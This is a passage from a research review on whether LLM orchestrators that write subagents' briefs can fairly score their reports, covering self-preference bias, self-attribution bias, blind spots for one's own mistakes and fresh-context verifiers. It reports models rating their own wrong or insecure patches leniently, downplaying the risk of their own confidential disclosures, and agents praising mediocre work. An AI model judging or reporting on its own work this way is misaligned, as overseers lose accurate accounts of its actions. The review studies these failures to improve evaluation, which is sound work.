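Naming the models has less predictable effects. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the source of each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, false labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one set of news articles but made no clear difference on another. A model's reputation may also affect its scores. Chae and colleagues describe earlier work in which judges from several companies gave higher scores to text labelled as Claude's.

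Tests of self-attribution bias seem to conflict with these results, since explicit labels alone had little effect in them. The difference may be partly due to what each test compares. Chae and colleagues found a gap of 0.43 points between work labelled "own" and work labelled "other". Comparing "own" with no label would show a gap of only about 0.15 points, because it leaves out the lower scores given to work labelled "other". The task may also matter. Labels changed scores for originality almost twice as much as scores for coherence, and they might matter even less when a judge can check whether the work is correct. No experiment has yet tried both kinds of test on the same models and tasks, so this explanation is tentative.

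Labels can also influence an orchestrator before it has any work to score. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), orchestrators chose among four subagents, one of which had a risky goal. Some tasks labelled each subagent by whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family. With true labels, the risky subagent received work in 62.3% of tasks, and its response determined what the system did in 18.1%. With reversed labels, these figures were 77.7% and 25.3%. In the paper's examples, the models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

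Orchestrators also gave subagents from their own family about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than an even split would have. This preference in assigning tasks doesn't show that an orchestrator would overrate the results.

### Scoring a subagent that runs on the same model

Self-preference is probably a minor concern for work that a judge can check, such as mathematics. It could matter more for open-ended reports, where it raised the rate at which judges voted for a worse answer by an average of about 7 percentage points on general instructions and 11 on questions of truthfulness. These differences in voting don't translate directly into marks on a rubric.

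The effect also depends on how the orchestrator uses the score. Suppose it adds half a point to everything its own model writes. If all the subagents run on that model, the bonus won't change which report comes first. In reinforcement learning, it won't affect the update either, because the baseline subtracts whatever all the scores have in common. But the bonus will let a report worth 6.5 pass a threshold of 7, and it will put subagents that run on other models at a disadvantage.

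The bias may vary between reports. If judges favour predictable text, an orchestrator that wrongly assumes sales rose might add more to the score of a report that explains the growth than to the score of one that corrects the mistake. None of these experiments tests this, because the judges scored answers to questions they hadn't written.

The orchestrator might even be too harsh on a subagent's report, which normally arrives labelled as another agent's work. Chae and colleagues found that such a label lowered scores. Nobody has measured whether this effect would outweigh the advantage of familiar prose.

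Language-model judges seem to err more because they don't know the right answer than because they favour their own. When a model judged answers to mathematics problems it had got wrong, it gave about 37% of its votes to another model's wrong answer over a correct one. That share was only about two percentage points higher when the wrong answer was its own, so removing self-preference would leave most of these mistakes in place.

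## Do evaluators favour work that follows their own instructions?

Self-preference doesn't apply when the subagent runs on a different model, but the orchestrator could still score the report too highly because the report does what the orchestrator asked for.

Attachment or blindness could lead an orchestrator to favour work that follows its own instructions. An attached orchestrator is reluctant to give up a plan because the plan is its own, much as Schoorman's supervisors may have been attached to employees they had wanted to hire. A blind orchestrator doesn't notice that the plan is wrong, because it reads the report with the same false belief it had when it wrote the brief. Seeing the actual sales figures would correct that belief, but an attached orchestrator might still find reasons to accept the report.

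No published experiment appears to have measured blindness or attachment in an orchestrator scoring its subagents' work. The evidence comes from related settings and is stronger for blindness.

### What a faulty brief does to the scores

In the earlier example, ten of 100 briefs contain a false premise. If the subagents follow every brief faithfully, 90 reports will be good and ten will be bad. An evaluator that checks only whether each report does what its brief asked will pass all ten bad ones. An evaluator that compares the reports with the users' original requests, and detects 70% of the bad ones, will pass three. If both evaluators accept all the good reports, 90% of the reports accepted by the first will be good, compared with 96.8% (90 of 93) for the second. The verifier gain is therefore zero when reports are judged against the brief and 6.8 percentage points when they are judged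 against the original request.

A more capable evaluator would still pass the same ten reports, because it would only apply the brief more exactly. The result doesn't require favouritism either, since an evaluator with no connection to the orchestrator would also pass them if the brief were its only standard.

Scoring against the brief does harm when subagents correct errors in their briefs. Suppose four of the ten subagents with faulty briefs find the truth and correct the premise, so that 94 of the 100 reports are good. The evaluator rejects those four good reports for departing from their briefs and accepts the other 96, of which 90 are good. This means 93.75% of the accepted reports are good, slightly worse than the 94% with no check.

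The 70% detection rate is an assumption, and an evaluator that shared the orchestrator's beliefs might again catch only one bad report in ten. If attachment leads an orchestrator to accept two of the seven bad reports it detects, five of the ten bad reports pass instead of three, and the share of accepted reports that are good falls from 96.8% to 94.7%. A count of acceptances can't show whether the orchestrator failed to detect a bad report or detected it and accepted it anyway.

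### Judges that score against a plan

Zhu and colleagues' auditor judges results strictly against the orchestrator's instructions, and other developers have built similar judges. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) includes a prompt for judging plan adherence, under which "an agent following a flawed plan perfectly scores high" and an agent that gets correct results by ignoring the plan scores low. This is a sensible way to find out whether a failure came from the plan or its execution, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to accept the work.

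*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the planner also writes the acceptance tests. The planner splits a task into subtasks and gives each one an instruction and a set of checks, some in Python and some in plain language. The executor never sees the user's task. A verifier applies the checks, and a subtask fails if any check fails. After three failed attempts, the planner sees what went wrong and writes a new plan.

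The researchers compared this with a similar system whose verifier had no special checks and judged each result against the subtask's instruction. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when the planner wrote the checks.

| Test | Checks written in Python | GPT-4.1 as planner | o3 as planner | Claude Sonnet 4 as planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 83% | +5.0 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
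| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 85% | +12.2 | +12.2 | +10.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81% | +6.6 | +6.0 | +11.0 |
| Olympiads (mathematics) | 68% | +12.2 | +11.5 | +9.6 |
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 3% | +0.6 | −10.0 | −14.4 |

So one model can write both the brief and the test and do well, at least in programming and mathematics. Most of the checks in those subjects ran as code, and running code can expose a mistake that the planner didn't foresee. On the questions about news articles, nearly all the checks were plain-language criteria, and those from two of the three planners did worse than the generic verifier.

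The generic verifier could search the articles, while the verifier applying the planner's plain-language checks saw only the result and the check, so poor criteria may not explain the difference. Both systems also judge subtasks by what the planner wrote, so the comparison can't show how many mistakes would have been caught by checking against the user's original request.

### Standards that the evaluator writes for itself

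An orchestrator may also write a reference answer or a rubric. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had judges answer a question themselves and then use their own answer as the reference for judging other models' answers. Averaged over the cases they tested, this raised the correlation between a model's ability to answer questions and its ability to judge answers by 0.35. The method helps when the judge knows the answer, but a judge that gets the question wrong compares other answers with its own mistake, which makes correct answers look wrong.

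Without a reference, the same judges seemed far worse at judging answers to questions they had got wrong. On a test of general knowledge, the 11 judges scored between 86 and 91 out of 100 on questions they had answered correctly and between 33 and 55 on the rest. Lin and colleagues trace the gap mainly to whether the answer under review was correct. Judges called answers correct too often, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. A lenient judge does well on easy questions, where most answers are right, and badly on hard ones, regardless of what it knows.

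An evaluator can favour its own work even when someone else wrote the rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a piece of code passes a particular test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed if GPT-5 had written the code as it was if an unrelated model had. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for a few judges. Only 3% of GPT-5's verdicts were wrong, but the errors were heavily concentrated in its own work. On a test of simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two judges showed a statistically significant bias.

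The experiment shows that a judge can misapply a fair criterion. It doesn't test rubrics that the judge wrote itself, because people or programs supplied all of these criteria. When an orchestrator writes its own rubric, the criteria themselves may also be wrong, like the one about how well the report explains the growth.

In a test of medical advice, Pombal and colleagues also found that judges favoured their own answers more on criteria that deduct marks for faults than on criteria that award marks for strengths. Nobody has tested whether the same holds for work done to a judge's own brief. If it does, a rubric should award marks for well-supported corrections instead of deducting marks for accepting false premises.

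The nearest thing to a test of the combined role is a translation study, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025). Three models each wrote short texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three models translated the texts into English. An independent scoring program ranked the translations in one condition, and the model that had written the texts ranked them in the other. The table shows how many places higher each model came on its own test than on its two rivals' tests.

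| Model | Wrote the texts | Wrote the texts and scored the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Half a place is a large advantage in a ranking with only three places, and each model ranked itself first when it held both roles. But each model also scored its own translations, so ordinary self-preference could explain the whole increase. Evidence that evaluators favour work done to their own instructions would be, for example, Claude overrating GPT's translations of Claude's texts compared with GPT's translations of Gemini's texts.

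The column for writing alone shows that models gained a little from setting the task even when an outside program did the scoring. The researchers also found that models translate text more accurately when it is in their own style. A subagent may likewise do slightly better work when a copy of itself writes its brief. If so, it would deserve some of any higher score it received.

### Judges that shape the work they score

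A brief might also influence a report's style, and the orchestrator could then favour the report for that style, regardless of whose plan it follows. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a strong version of this influence. Three "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students against each other.

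The preference leakage score measures the bias by comparing how two teachers judge the same student. If a student wins 60% of contests when its own teacher judges and 40% when the rival's teacher does, the average is 50%, and its own teacher's figure is 20% above that. The score is the mean of this excess for the two students in a contest. With Mistral 7B as the student model, it was 23.6% for the pairing of GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

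The teachers could not reliably recognise their own students' writing. Yet in a separate test, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits. A judge can therefore favour work it has shaped without recognising it.

The bias depended heavily on how the teacher had influenced the student:

| Teacher's influence | Preference leakage score |
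|---|---|
| Student trained on the teacher's answers | 23.6% |
| Student trained on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers | 5.2% |
| Student given four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt | −2.7% |

The examples produced no favouritism, and they are the closest match to a brief, which is also text in a prompt. This suggests that a subagent with fixed weights won't pick up enough of the orchestrator's style from a brief to benefit. It is weak evidence about false premises, because a subagent can use its own words to repeat a brief's false claim that sales grew. Training on a teacher's choices did produce some bias, and it is closer to training a subagent on its orchestrator's scores.

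### Attachment to a failing choice

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) looked for attachment by repeating Staw's investment experiment with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. Playing a financial executive, the model gave $10 million to one of two divisions, learned how that division had done, and then split another $20 million between them. In other runs, a predecessor had made the first choice. When the chosen division had done badly, o4-mini gave that division an average of $4.65 million if the model had made the first choice and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. Staw's students, by contrast, had invested the most when the bad choice was their own.

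Responsibility for the first choice may not explain the small difference. The researchers also told the model that had made that choice that senior management was watching and its job depended on sound judgement, which might have made it more cautious. The scenario also follows Staw's closely, down to its 1967 setting, so o4-mini may have recognised the famous experiment and answered as a rational investor should.

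Such recognition can matter a great deal. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120B on a different classic experiment, the Asch conformity experiment, in which a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer. The model never followed the group when the prompt described a routine task, but it did so in 83% of trials when the prompt named the experiment.

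In a second study, o4-mini advised a vice president who had made the first investment. It never endorsed putting more money into a division that had done badly. But it endorsed reinvestment in only 5.6% of cases when the division had done well, so it may have objected to any reinvestment.

The results changed when two agents discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. Hierarchical pairs, in which one agent decided and the other only advised, escalated by favouring the failing division in 46.2% of trials, compared with 99.2% for peers who decided jointly. In every trial, the agents were responsible for the earlier bad result. No pairs inherited the choice for comparison, so the discussion itself, rather than their responsibility, could have caused the escalation. The paper's figures also conflict. One of the divisions received an average of 46% of the money from hierarchical pairs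 and 99% from peer pairs, which would average about 73% overall, but the paper gives 49%.

The single-model results are evidence against a model having a general attachment to its own choices. Pairs with one decision-maker escalated less than half as often as pairs of peers, which is evidence against the idea that concentrating authority causes escalation. This is also a reason not to rely on a second agent that shares responsibility for the plan. None of these results are direct evidence about scoring, since o4-mini was dividing a budget and had no subagent's work to assess.

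Barkett and colleagues did produce strong favouritism by giving the model a personal stake. It played a finance chief who had championed a declining division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, was getting divorced and had a child's tuition to pay. On average, the model gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. The study had no comparison without the life story, and the options gave the character a financial motive. Few orchestrators have such a prompt, but a developer who writes "you are the lead architect and you own this plan" might add a little of the same pressure for no benefit.

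Experiments on sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent, have had mixed results. Bose found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B in either famous or invented scenarios, whether or not the prompt named the bias. But *CogBias* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which models recommended continuing with failing projects once the prompt mentioned past spending. Even a clear sunk-cost effect wouldn't show that a model is attached to its own plan, because it could give weight to past spending no matter who had made the plan.

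### A manager and a shopkeeper on the same model

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a real but very small business, a shop in the company's offices. In the second phase, Anthropic added another agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval. Both agents ran on the same model.

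After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But when Claudius asked permission to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents were also willing to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month, until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Anthropic concludes that Cash "shared many of the deficiencies and blind spots of Claudius" because both were the same model.

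Cash seems to have missed the problem with being lenient to customers, rather than favoured its own instructions. Its rules required a profit margin of at least 50%, and leniency usually lowers margins, so a manager attached to those rules would have refused more of the requests.

This was a case study, though, not a controlled test. Anthropic changed the shop's models, tools and instructions over the same period, and it never tried a chief executive that ran on a different model. The account doesn't give the number of requests that deserved approval. Anthropic also suspects that training to be helpful made its agents too generous, and another company's model might have the same fault. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer seems to have helped more than the chief executive did.

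*VReAct* (2026) gives a similar explanation for weak judges in a small pilot with an 8-billion-parameter model. The judges used the same model and saw the same tool outputs as the agent they were checking, so they were "least reliable exactly where the actor is".

### One model that designs the work and scores it

Mimosa, a scientific research system, comes close to having one model both instruct and evaluate, and it also has an outside measure of success. In *Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 designs a team of agents for a task and writes each agent's prompt. The same model then reads the record of the run and scores it from 0 to 1 on how well the team met the goal, how well the agents worked together, the quality of the output and the plausibility of the answer. The designer makes one change, such as rewriting a prompt, and the system keeps it only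 if the average score rises. The process stops after ten rounds or when the score reaches 0.9.

Separate scripts check whether each of the 102 tasks is actually solved. Compared with using the first design, repeated redesign changed the success rate as follows:

| Model carrying out the work | First design | After redesign |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o | 18.6% | 21.6% |
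| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 30.3% |

With DeepSeek, the judge's scores seem to have been accurate enough to guide real improvement, even though the judge was scoring its own model's designs. Some of the gain could have come from having more attempts. With Haiku, up to ten rounds of redesign brought no improvement, and the one-point drop amounts to about one task. Yet the judge's scores, pooled across the three models, rose on average in each of the first eight rounds. A system that keeps whatever its judge scores highest will tend to show rising scores whether or not the work improves.

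Legrand and colleagues haven't measured how closely the scores track success, and they ran each configuration only once. They leave open whether using one model for both roles creates "self-reinforcing optimization tendencies" and suggest trying different models for the two. Comparing the scores with the scripts' results would be an easy first step, since the system already records its runs. But if the judge gave failed runs high scores, it might simply overrate all designs, so only a comparison with another model's designs would show whether it favours its own.

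### Crossing writers with scorers

A proper test would independently vary which model writes the brief and which model scores the result. Two models from different developers, A and B, would each write briefs for the same set of user requests. Researchers would supply the source documents, so they would know the correct answers and could tell which briefs contained a false premise. For each faulty brief, a third model would write one report that follows the premise and one that corrects it. A and B would each score every report. As in the proposed training experiment, some briefs should be sound.

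Suppose the two models accept the reports that follow a false premise at these rates:

| | Scored by A | Scored by B |
|---|---|---|
| Brief written by A | 70% | 40% |
| Brief written by B | 50% | 60% |

On average, the models accept 65% of the bad reports that follow their own briefs and 45% of those that follow the other's, a gap of 20 points. For A's briefs alone, the gap would be 30 points, but ten of those points arise because A is more lenient overall. With about 200 bad reports for each of the four combinations of evaluator and brief writer, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of ten points.

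Attachment to a brief can affect a model's scores only if the model has some sign that it wrote the brief. Each model should therefore score reports written to its own brief in the conversation where it wrote that brief. When it scores reports written to the other model's brief, its conversation should contain a brief it wrote for an unrelated task, to keep the two conditions as similar as possible. Self-attribution bias gives some reason to expect an effect, although here the model would have written only the brief and not the work being scored.

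The researchers should run the scoring twice, once against the brief and once against the user's original request. The difference in verifier gain would provide a measured detection rate to replace the assumed 70%.

To separate attachment from blindness, the researchers should use some false premises that A and B wrote unprompted and insert others into the briefs afterwards. A model that makes a mistake unprompted probably believes it, so it may miss the same mistake when scoring. It has no prior belief in an inserted mistake, but the conversation still presents the brief as its own. If the gap were 20 points for the models' own mistakes and five for the inserted ones, attachment would explain about five points and blindness the other 15.

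## Is a fresh context enough to make the evaluator independent?

The simplest way to separate the duties is to have the same model judge the work in a new conversation, which takes one extra model call and no second model. The evaluator shouldn't be biased toward the brief, because nothing in the new conversation shows that the same model wrote it, but it still shares any false assumptions the orchestrator had.

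### The same work in two conversations

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured how much a model's judgement depends on where the work appears. They had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate code patches and other actions from 0 to 10 in three versions of the conversation. In the same-turn version, the model wrote a patch and rated it in one reply. In the previous-turn version, the patch appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the baseline version, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation.

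The clearest results come from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source software, because each patch either passes the project's tests or fails them. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common, and measured how well GPT-5's ratings of its own patches separated correct ones from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version.

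AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Out of 100 pairs of one good and one bad patch, GPT-5 ranked about one wrongly in a new conversation, and eight or eleven when the patch appeared as its own work.

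Raising every score equally would not change the AUROC, because the ranking would stay the same. The fall in AUROC therefore means that GPT-5 raised the scores of its bad patches more than those of its good ones.

The fall in AUROC also matters more than its size suggests if the score decides which patches are accepted. Suppose the scores of good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width, and a developer sets the pass mark so that 90% of good patches pass. About 2% of bad patches then pass at an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 24% at 0.92 and 33% at 0.89. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but a drop of a few hundredths near the top of the scale can easily let through ten times as many bad patches.

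Models also became more lenient about risk. In one test, they were about five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented it as their own. Some ratings reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the disclosure was its own earlier action. Reversals towards greater severity were five to ten times less common.

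Telling a model who wrote the work had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues kept the patch in a user's message and changed only the stated author, and a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. The bias was strongest on work the model had just produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as its own. The conversation format alone therefore can't explain GPT-5's leniency, and the model probably recognises its own work in some way. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated the risk of code had no consistent effect.

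Results were less consistent on material the models hadn't written. In the paper's ranking of ten models on ethical scenarios of this kind, three became more lenient on average when the text appeared as their own, and seven became harsher. But the bias did appear in some tests with outside material, including one on risky computer use.

A test on stock examples can therefore make an evaluator look better than it is. Claude Sonnet 4's near-perfect score on GPT-5's patches does not show how a model will judge patches it has just written. If an orchestrator scores its subagents, developers need to test it on live runs, with the conversation that produced the briefs still in its context.

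### Which part applies to an orchestrator

These results are direct evidence about agents that review their own work, but only indirect evidence about orchestrators, which write the brief and evaluate a report written by a subagent. The report usually reaches the orchestrator as an outside message, much as the patches did in the baseline version. If the bias affects only text presented as the model's own, the orchestrator may judge the report fairly.

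The brief, however, does appear as the model's own text. The orchestrator has to doubt something it wrote a few turns earlier to notice that a report rests on a false premise. This resembles the previous-turn version, in which models were more lenient than in a new conversation, though GPT-5 was even worse at judging its patches in the same-turn version. The bias could therefore make the orchestrator less likely to question the claim that cargo-bike sales rose, even if it doesn't make it more lenient toward the subagent's prose.

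Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested something close to this with planted mistakes. The same mistake appeared either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message, and Tsui measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{success rate when the mistake is in the model's reply}}{\text{success rate when it is in the user's message}}$$

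A model that recovers from 80% of mistakes in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The average blind spot across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Some of the mistakes were in trivial sums, so the models had the knowledge to correct them.

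Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding the single word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3% without any training. So a well-placed prompt to reconsider may achieve much of the same effect as starting a new conversation. Tsui's models also weren't told to look for mistakes, whereas an orchestrator that scores a report has at least been asked to judge it.

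### What a fresh reviewer finds

A new conversation may help less in practice than it does in tests with planted mistakes. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and put them in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed some of the others because they lacked the necessary knowledge, which a new conversation can't supply.

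In the earlier example, an orchestrator accepts five of ten bad reports, three through blindness and two through attachment. If a new evaluator with a fresh context is just as blind, it can catch only the two accepted through attachment.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews of longer work in old and new conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces in Korean, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. In the table, precision is the share of reported faults that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

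| Review | What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | The work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Old conversation, one review | The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New conversation with the request | The user's request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Old conversation, second review | The full history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

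Review in a new conversation was clearly better than a second review in the old one. Its lead over a single review in the old conversation was only 1.5 points, which chance could easily explain. Song originally reported a significant lead over the single review too, but withdrew that claim after excluding one run whose records were of doubtful origin. Review in a new conversation ranked first in only one of three runs.

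Reviewers in new conversations wrote in English and the others wrote in Korean, which complicates the comparison. The program that matched their findings to the planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors found by the English reviews and hidden a real advantage of new conversations. English might also have helped the model reason, which would make new conversations look more effective than they are.

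A later analysis in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared what the reviewers found. Two reviews in separate new conversations shared 52.2% of their findings, while a review in a new conversation and one in the old conversation shared 59.9%. If the old conversation had kept the model from finding particular errors, the second figure should have been lower. A fresh context doesn't seem to have changed which errors the model could find, at least in this small set of work.

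Khullar and colleagues may have found a much clearer benefit than Song because they asked for a different kind of judgement. Their models gave a score, which leaves room for generosity, while Song's had to list faults. Asking for faults might counteract leniency in the old conversation, much as "Wait" did in Tsui's experiment. No one has tested both kinds of request on the same work.

Saving computation is rarely a reason to keep the old conversation. Song estimates that a new review takes about 5,000 tokens, while a typical working session has more than 50,000, so a new conversation may even need less computation, although the old one can reuse what the system has already computed on the history. The estimate covers only reading the work. An evaluator that repeats the searches for the cargo-bike report would use far more tokens.

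### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system that gives the evaluator its own role, tools and standards as well as its own context. The engineer had found that agents tended to praise their own work confidently even when it was plainly mediocre, especially in visual design, where no test can settle the matter. For building whole applications, the system works as follows:

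1. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It leaves out detailed technical choices, because a mistake there would spread through the later work.
2. Before each stage of work, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and they revise it until they agree on what "done" means. One of these agreements, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria.
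3. The generator builds that part, checks its own work and hands it over.
4. The evaluator uses the running application through a browser, as a user would, and looks for faults. It then scores product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality.
5. Each criterion has a minimum score. If the work falls below any one of them, it goes back to the generator with detailed comments.

The engineer used a simpler loop for web pages, with 5 to 15 rounds of design and criticism. Both agents received the same four criteria: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The engineer gave the first two more weight because Claude already did well on the others. The engineer also showed the evaluator scored examples so that its judgments would match the engineer's taste.

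The first designs, made before the evaluator had commented on anything, were already better than those made without the criteria, so part of the improvement came from telling the generator what good work looks like. As a side effect, a phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" pushed the designs towards a similar look. Scores generally rose over the rounds, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

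Separating the evaluator from the generator didn't by itself remove leniency. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults, then explained them away and approved the work. They also tested superficially. The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong, and rewrote its prompt over several rounds until the scores were reasonable. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was far easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

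The main benefit of a separate context may be that a developer can tell the evaluator to assume the work is faulty. The same instruction could keep an agent that also has to build something from making progress. An orchestrator that followed it might keep sending back good reports instead of getting on with the plan.

According to yx-yan's summary of Anthropic's figures, a single agent took 20 minutes and $9 to build a program that lets users make retro video games, while the full system took six hours and $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full system's games were playable. However, its planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so the evaluator alone doesn't explain the extra cost or the better result.

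The evaluator became less useful as the model improved. With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the build into stages and had the evaluator check the application only at the end. A music-production program built this way took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps, such as a record button that didn't capture sound and clips that users couldn't drag along the timeline. But the engineer concluded that the evaluator was unnecessary overhead on tasks the newer model could do reliably alone.

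These are one engineer's observations on a few projects, and the evaluator was tuned to that engineer's preferences. The observations are useful evidence about how such systems fail, but they don't measure how much separation helps.

The evaluator in this system is also less independent than it may seem, because it helps define "done". Agreeing on the standard in advance stops the evaluator from lowering it to suit the finished work. But if a planner's specification called for a section explaining the growth in cargo-bike sales, the two agents could agree on good criteria for that section before either had checked whether sales had grown.

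When the user sets the standard, the orchestrator's mistakes don't automatically become part of it, though the user can still set a bad one. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced a feature in 2026 in which the user writes a rubric and a separate grader applies it in its own context. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains that the grader reports which criteria passed or failed, and the agent uses that explanation in its next attempt.

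Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* generalises the advice: "Separate, fresh-context verifier subagents tend to outperform self-critique." The guide gives no figures to support this. It recommends checking work against the specification, which is sound if the specification is right.

### A verifier that never sees the brief

*ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluator does not see the orchestrator's brief. The orchestrator never solves the problem itself. It can ask a worker to try a particular approach, ask another to compare several candidate answers and produce a better one, or propose an answer for acceptance. The orchestrator keeps one running conversation, while every worker starts with a fresh context. All of them run on the same model.

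A proposed answer goes to a verifier instructed to assume that the answer is wrong and try to refute it. For coding problems, the verifier sees the problem and the program. For short-answer questions, it sees the problem and the final answer, but not the steps behind it. If the verifier can't refute the answer, the run ends. If it can, it supplies a rival answer and the orchestrator continues. Each run allows five proposals, and the fifth is accepted without a check so that an overly suspicious verifier can't keep the run going forever.

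This splits acceptance between the orchestrator, which chooses what to propose, and the verifier, which can block it. The verifier judges the proposal against the original problem, so a wrong answer isn't acceptable just because it follows a misguided brief. Meng and Zhang also tell the orchestrator never to state or hint at an answer in its instructions to workers, so the workers should have less to defer to.

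They tested the system on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and ran each version three times. Removing the verifier had these effects:

| Model in every role | Accuracy with verifier | Accuracy without | Cost per question with verifier | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.7% | 64.0% | 4.6 cents | 2.2 cents |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 46.0% | 4.4 cents | 2.6 cents |
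| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.3% | 72.0% | 15.7 cents | 11.7 cents |

The verifier may have helped two models and hurt the third, but the differences are too small to tell. A single question is worth two points in each run, and without the verifier the standard deviation between runs was 5.3 to 8.0 points. It is clearer that the verifier adds computation, because each rejection gives the orchestrator a new budget of worker calls. The whole system scored 4.7 to 18.0 points higher than a single answer from each model. Comparisons supplied about half to three-quarters of the final answers, while the verifier's rivals supplied at most 12%.

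The result is probably weak partly because refuting a bare answer to a hard question often requires solving the question. If the worker failed because the model doesn't know enough, a fresh copy will probably fail too.

The orchestrator's briefs didn't consistently help either. When workers received only the problem, without a suggested approach, accuracy rose 7.3 points with GPT-OSS, fell 3.3 points with DeepSeek and stayed the same with Gemma.

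### What the evaluator should see

The case for withholding information from the evaluator is strongest for the author's reasoning. An explanation can make a bad decision sound sensible, and an evaluator that reads it may make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Outcomes*, a guide for developers, describes a grader that can't see the author's reasoning. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides from 2026, recommends giving a code reviewer the list of changes without the author's explanation of them.

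But an evaluator that can't see the reasoning behind a report may be independent and still have too little information for its judgment to deserve much weight. Suppose the cargo-bike subagent adjusted last year's figures because a trade association had changed its definition of a cargo bike. An evaluator that sees only the report and the raw figures may reject this correct adjustment. Meng and Zhang's orchestrator has instructions to trust a comparison over the verifier's objection because the comparing worker read the steps and the verifier saw only the answer.

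The evaluator usually needs the evidence, as distinct from the reasoning. When Xu, Mitra and colleagues tested a planning system on questions about news articles, the checks that performed worst had no access to the articles. A cargo-bike evaluator should get the sales tables, the subagent's sources and preferably a search tool, since the subagent may have collected only sources that supported the claim of growth.

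The evaluator should see the user's request so that it can tell whether the report answers the right question, but it should not see the orchestrator's brief, because a false premise in the brief could become the standard for the evaluation.

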